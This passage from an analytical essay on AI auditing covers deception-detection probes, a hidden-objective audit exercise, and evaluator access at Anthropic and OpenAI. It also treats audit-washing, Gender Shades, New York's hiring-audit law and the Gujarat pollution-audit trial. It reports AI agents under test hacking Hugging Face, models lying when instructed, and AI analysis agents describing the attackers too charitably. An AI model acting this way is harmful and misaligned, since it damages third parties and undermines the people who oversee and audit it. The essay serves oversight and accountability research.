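For the lie task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model is told to deceive and gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90, and those with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Goyal and colleagues conclude that data doesn't fully replace access. But thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the lack of activations, which is useful if a company will share transcripts but not activations.

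These scores fell sharply when the probes were tested on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user seems dangerous. Adding more transcripts often lowered the second score slightly. The probes may partly have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not help detect a model that lies unprompted. The 0.67 is a better guide to what an auditor can expect, because she rarely knows in advance what kind of lie she is looking for.

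The experiment is a good argument against a single rule for all audits, but its numbers won't transfer directly to real ones. The models in the fairness and substitution tasks were tiny programs with five inputs. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 attempts at each setting, and a real auditor can't pick out the best one because she doesn't know the right answer. A better method might also achieve more with the same access. Computing power probably matters more than the table suggests, since the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters in each of its parts, while an investigator may need to pay for AI systems to read thousands of long transcripts.

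### Genuine records that mislead

A company can also deceive an auditor without changing any answer. Suppose that, among applicants who repaid earlier loans, the bank approves 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. The auditor asks for 400 records from each group, and the bank hides the gap by sending real records of 200 approvals and 200 refusals for each.

White-box access would not expose this, because the activations for those 800 applicants would also be real. The auditor needs to draw the sample herself from a complete list and to check that the list is complete, preferably against records the bank doesn't control, such as the letters applicants received. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their method to cover deployment logs and the auditor's freedom to choose her next question. For this kind of deception, these look more valuable than another layer of activations.

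### What a look inside can find

The best-known evidence for giving auditors deep access comes from an exercise published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions failed.

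Supporters of deep access would predict this result, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so its success alone can't show which of them mattered. The two teams also had different members, and a single failure with ordinary access might be partly due to skill or luck.

Access to a model's internals is also less useful if nobody knows how to interpret them. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked inside a small open model while it answered 54 moral prompts. They used software from the nonprofit research lab Transluce that lists the model's active neurons (the individual units in its layers) and describes each one. An AI system writes these descriptions from examples of text that activate the neuron.

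About 5% of the neurons on the lists had descriptions related to ethics. These neurons tended to rank higher by activity in trolley problems, where someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The highest-ranked one was typically third in those problems and ninth in the other prompts.

Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding from the 5% that ethics plays little part in the model's answers, or from third place that it plays a large one. A very active neuron may have no effect on the verdict, and neurons with no ethical label may contribute much to the moral judgment, for instance by encoding how many people would die. They distinguish four things an auditor might measure: how common ethics-related activity is, how highly it ranks, what the model decides, and whether the activity causes the decision. They measured only the first three. To test the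 fourth, an auditor would have to turn the relevant neurons up or down and see whether the verdict changed. Other researchers have changed models' moral answers in this way.

Simpler problems also call for caution. Nobody checked the neurons' descriptions against these prompts, and Dasdan and colleagues kept only one answer to each prompt. In the 31 trolley problems, the model recommended intervening 19 times, recommended against it once and gave no definite recommendation 11 times. An auditor with this kind of white-box access would still be far from knowing whether a model has moral competence or merely imitates it.

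### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers began giving outsiders internal access in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators are supposed to examine that material on the public's behalf and publish their evidence and conclusions.

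The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI divided the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November 2026). The table gives the main question for each organisation, and its access as Transluce and Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) describe it.

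| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) produce misbehaviour that its own checks missed? | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
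| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |

Apollo Research had argued for much more access, equal to that of employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) holds that testing only the finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this.

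The assessors' own accounts support the critics on that point. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, about as long as the shortest audits on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

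The rules on publication may matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's team can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log to publish that. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

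Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is serious if Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will see them even though the public won't.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that other people could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a bad decision in the past, because more time can't fix it.

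### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up.

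METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, but a reader who doubts the conclusion still can't check it. An audit is supposed to rest on evidence that others can inspect, and heavy redaction leaves something closer to expert testimony. A second evaluator with access to the same material could partly make up for this by confirming or disputing METR's reading, which would be valuable because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

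An earlier case shows what an outsider can add. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described the speed-up as roughly two instead of less than two.

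The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would have been equally true of a speed-up of 1.3, and readers couldn't tell the difference. To correct this impression, METR needed the private version of a document, not activations or weights, and it had that version only because Anthropic supplied it.

METR has also been open about changes to its own work. It published both the original and updated versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and explained the differences (METR, 2026).

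### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goyal and colleagues, only one external investigation followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of that investigation in unusual detail.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI added, about matters such as what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well the company had investigated itself.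 OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

The investigators read transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including their unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not themselves retrieve data from OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. A thorough investigation would need more access, as METR had argued before. According to The Decoder, it would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

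OpenAI supplied the evidence in stages, so the investigation also allows a rough comparison of different amounts of access. It was planned for two days and began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They revised their report substantially. For example, they had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

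They also tested whether the evidence was complete. The agents had left one another messages, so the investigators picked 100 of these at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The bank's auditor could use the same kind of check to test for hand-picked records. The check isn't conclusive, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a company that removed the same agents from both would pass. The investigators could compare one point with a source outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off agreed with the transcripts.

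The investigators could not read everything in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate lies but couldn't rule them out. Access to more material would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse without better tools for reading that material.

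### What closeness costs

Before METR's team moved in, the critic SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a real check on the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

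METR later criticized the August risk report, which counts against the claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to contradict it. But a published disagreement can't show how many others the evaluators softened or dropped, and METR's report on Hugging Face gives some reason to wonder whether there were any. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

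METR stands by its substantive conclusions and is unusually candid for an auditor, but the pressure it describes would affect any evaluator whose access depends on an invitation. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a company could not punish a harsh report by keeping the next auditor out.

### The same audit at several levels of access

An experiment could test both sides' claims in this dispute. Researchers could build 40 models with planted faults and have separate teams audit every model at each of four levels of access: answers only, answers and activations, those plus training data, and all of these plus documents and staff. They would assign teams to levels at random and give them equal time. If teams with only answers found 50% of the faults and teams that also had activations found 80%, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points,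 so luck would be unlikely to explain it.

The researchers should include some models without planted faults, since a team that reports a problem everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also give some of the answers-only teams ten times as many queries. If those teams then matched the teams with more access at finding unfair gaps but not hidden objectives, a company would have a good case for withholding its activations from a fairness auditor but a poor one for withholding them from an auditor looking for deception. Some faults should lie outside the model, such as a missing batch of records or a public summary more reassuring than the private figures. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers would learn more about which access works best than about how many faults real audits miss.

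The experiment could also test whether auditors who work close to the developer find more faults but report them less fully. Some teams would spend months in the developer's offices, while others would receive the same files and interview the same staff by video. Judges who didn't know which team had written which report would then compare each one with the list of planted faults and the team's private notes. They could count how many faults each team found, and how many of those it left out of the published report or played down.

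## Whether audits change what companies do

A company can carry on as before even after an auditor with full access finds a serious fault and reports all of it. Sceptics think this usually happens. Some add that a weak audit does more harm than no audit, because the company can use it to answer its critics.

### Audit-washing

Goodman and Tréhu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, call this second problem "audit-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". A company takes credit for an audit that was too narrow, vague or lenient to test what people were worried about.

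HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, is a standard example. It hired a consultancy called ORCAA to audit its software, then told customers that the software had passed. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) points out that it did so only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

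Even a tough audit may not change much. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, led it. In a July 2020 report, her team harshly criticized the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of the auditors' proposals, and the report contained no binding commitments. The president of one campaign group said the recommendations would be "a road map without a vehicle" unless Facebook acted on them.

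Murphy herself wrote in 2021 that the audit had achieved important, tangible results, which Facebook's later crises had overshadowed. Goodman and Tréhu reply that nobody could say whether it had succeeded, because nobody had decided beforehand what would count as failure or what the company would have to do if it failed. Their criticism seems right, and it would also apply to an audit of a chatbot.

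These cases prove that audit-washing happens. They can't show how common it is, since critics naturally write about the audits that went wrong.

### What became of the published audits

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. For each kind of auditor, they looked for documented consequences, such as a fine, a new policy or a change to the system. They concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want.

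Audits by academics had the least effect on companies. Most academics measured a problem and published a paper but did not follow up. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability", while about a third contained some form of the word "bias".

Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing adverts. They also helped end the use of a liver-allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. The American Civil Liberties Union also won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and the British legal group Foxglove helped stop an algorithm that set students' A-level grades.

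Birhane and colleagues think these auditors succeeded because they named a specific target, demanded a specific change and took their findings to people who could force it. This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't show that it's right. Journalists choose stories that are already close to scandal, and the survey covered two of the most prominent outlets for this work, not a random sample of reporters. Some of the systems might have changed without an audit. The survey also gives no overall success rate, so the claim that few audits work is an impression from a large body of material.

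The same material can support a more hopeful reading. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) emphasises that audits outside universities often bring significant sanctions, such as the £12.7 million fine that Britain's data protection regulator imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. An academic with the same evidence would have had no legal power to impose that fine.

### Gender Shades

One academic audit changed products, and a follow-up measured the change. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ by name. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time and about darker-skinned women between 21% and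 35% of the time.

In 2019, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second test, *Actionable Auditing*. In August 2018, they had run the same photographs through the three companies' updated software and through software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
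|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their software, and each new version improved most for the group that the old one had served worst. In 2018, the two unnamed companies' software performed about as badly as the named companies' software had a year earlier. It looks as though a company fixes its product when a critic names the company, but ignores criticism of its competitors.

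Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which weakens that conclusion, because they may also have been improving from a worse start. The three companies that were tested that year are a small group, and they could have tuned their software to the kind of photograph they knew the auditors would use. Still, falls of 18 to 30 percentage points in little over a year are hard to attribute to chance, and the audit is the most obvious explanation for why all three companies worked on the same problem at once.

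The audit also influenced people outside those companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had been testing face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji, Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of official auditing that *Gender Shades* exposed. When NIST measured these differences in 2019, it reported misidentification rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. The audit also directly informed an engineering standard for face analysis software. Counting only changes to the audited products would miss both effects.

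### Few audits in New York

*Gender Shades* was a voluntary, public audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, so it should show what happens when auditing becomes routine.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and 13 of the notices that the law also requires. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe this as fewer than 5% of *covered* employers, but nobody knows how many of the 391 were covered. The law lets each employer judge whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring decisions to need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not be using any such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't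 apply to the software it uses. An outsider can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. New York's hiring software may be mostly fair, but it is equally possible that employers with worse results stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them, in which case the published audits overrepresent good results.

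New York City is responsible for catching employers who violate Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the responsible city department had done little to look for violations itself. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

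Sceptics can fairly point out that compulsory audits produced little in New York. But the city let employers decide whether they needed an audit and then barely checked, so this is weak evidence about how an enforced law would work. No one measured whether hiring became fairer, and the number of visible audits doesn't show whether it did. Even 391 audits could have done no good, while the 18 that were visible could have done some if the law frightened other employers into dropping bad software.

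### Evidence from older kinds of audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues argue about how audits should be designed, although they are often cited as sceptics. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. In their view, an audit may be no better than the company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the questions and has no duty to act on the answers. But they also compare audits in other areas, including company accounts, food, nursing homes and medical devices, and find that the arrangements vary enormously and that some work better than others.

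The evidence is clearest for auditor independence. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested favour lenient garages, and garages that can sell them other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before. But an auditor who returns to the same company learns how it works, and studies of compulsory auditor rotation have found mixed results.

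Audit results also seem to depend on how inspectors are trained and whether visits are announced. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods, which suggests that announced visits partly measure how well an organisation prepares for them.

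The evidence on publishing results is less clear. One study found that food businesses complied better when inspectors had to disclose their findings, but others found no benefit. Raji, Xu and colleagues warn that these features may depend on one another. For example, better access may achieve nothing if the auditor is afraid to use it.

### The Gujarat trial

Most of these studies compare audits that differ in several ways at once. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a better test in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories it required to have audits.

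Gujarat had required audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

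The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. In the treatment group, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept her.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
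4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made unannounced checks on factories still under the old rules. The results for fine particles from boiler chimneys show how bad the old audits were.

| Readings for particles, old rules | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
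|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. A cluster of results just inside a limit could also mean that factories cleaned up exactly as much as the law requires, but the rechecks ruled that out.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Some reports were still false, since 39% of the particle readings were just within the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories they had been assigned to than at those that had hired them. So the improvement came from the auditors' incentives, and can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

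About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution in the treatment group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary between factories. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory far over the limit had much more to fear from an honest report than one slightly over it. A few very high readings in the control group also inflated the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

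The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which ones had an effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers had not randomised their timing, so that evidence is weaker.

### From factories to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. The auditor's dilemma is the part most likely to carry over to AI. A firm that an employer hires to audit its software in New York has much the same reason to be lenient as one that measured chimney smoke in Surat. Evaluators who work inside AI developers by invitation face similar pressure. In Gujarat, licences, rotation and the threat of disbarment all existed on paper but did not outweigh the pressure to be lenient.

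Rechecking would work for only some AI audits. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, and so should two auditors who put the same 400 questions about eviction law to the same version of a chatbot and use the same answer key. A regulator could therefore have a second auditor repeat one audit in five, provided the developer kept the tested version available. But if the criterion is that a system should "respect human dignity", two honest auditors may well disagree, and a bonus for matching the second auditor's judgment would reward the first for guessing it.

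The larger difference is what happens after the report. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of these factories in the year before the trial, so their owners had good reason to worry about an accurate reading. Employers in New York have much less to fear, because they have no minimum impact ratio to meet and there is little enforcement. If the city changed only how employers get their auditors, it would probably get more accurate figures but not much change in hiring.

 

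### Systems that nobody audits

In much of the world, there are few or no audits to judge as good or bad. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published, independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over ten years, and found fewer than 20. They found no full published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

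The people audits miss are often those with the least power to object. Between 2019 and 2020 Eticas, the auditing organisation that published the paper, examined a South American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children by their risk of harm. Its developers had trained it to predict whether the state would separate a child from their family, because that was the outcome the model could predict best. Like the American hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness, the system predicted a convenient substitute for the outcome that mattered, so a child whose abuse the authorities never learned of would count as safe.

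The system's advertised score was also misleading. Its AUROC of 0.94 meant that it nearly always ranked a child who was later separated above one who wasn't. But only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and the system raised an alert only for the 5% with the highest scores, which caught 73% of the children who were separated. Among 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300 who would be separated, and miss the other 81.

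Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on the report, and assume the system is still running. They contrast this audit with Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian program that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The Inter-American Development Bank published that audit, including a warning that the program underestimated the risk to younger women.

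Lack of access is another obstacle. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of the city's face recognition system. The law allowed the system to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but the examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on it. The system was declared unconstitutional.

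Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame funding more than a lack of skill. Eticas has worked in these regions only when a development bank, aid agency or United Nations programme chose to pay for it, never because a law required it. About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in poorer countries, and as far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, none makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants. They want funders to require it and to secure publication rights before anyone knows what the auditor will find.

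An auditing organisation has an interest in this conclusion, and much of the evidence comes from its own cases, including two unpublished audits in countries it does not name. It also compares the number of published audits with the number of firms selling AI assurance in Britain, which a government study put at 524. These counts measure different things, and many British audits are private too. But even if the search missed half of the audits, there would be fewer than 40 for regions that contain most of the world's people.

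The proposed remedy also needs to keep projects from choosing and paying their own auditors. Gujarat required audits by law, and a market developed in which auditors sold cheap, false reports. A development bank that required audits without this safeguard might get the same result.

### Randomising the rules for AI audits

A regulator could settle much of this dispute by copying the design of the Gujarat trial. It could recruit 300 suppliers of hiring software and divide them at random into three groups. The first would have no audit until the trial was over. The second would choose and pay their own auditors, as they do now. The third would get randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, and a different auditor would repeat one audit in five. The regulator should randomly assign suppliers rather than employers, because many employers use the same program and a fix for one would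 reach them all.

Before the trial and a year later, researchers would send each program matched applications from equally qualified men and women and record the gap in selection rates, without knowing which group each supplier was in. If the change in this gap varied between suppliers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a comparison between two groups of 100 suppliers would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. With 25 suppliers in each group, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and the trial could easily miss a worthwhile improvement.

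If the gap shrank no more in either audited group than in the unaudited one, the sceptics would be right about this kind of audit. If it shrank only where the regulator had assigned the auditors, the defenders of better design would be right. If the auditors in the third group reported more faults but the gap did not change, that would suggest weak enforcement was the problem. The regulator could test this by telling a random half of the suppliers that it would penalise any gap above a stated size.

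A similar trial could fill the gap in the *Gender Shades* follow-up. Auditors would test 60 products, send every company its results privately, and then publish the names of a random half immediately and the other half six months later. Just before the second publication, they would retest all 60 on new cases. Every company would have the same information about its faults, so any extra improvement among the first 30 would be due to publicity. The delay would leave some customers using faulty products without a warning, so the auditors should exclude any fault that could seriously hurt someone in the meantime.
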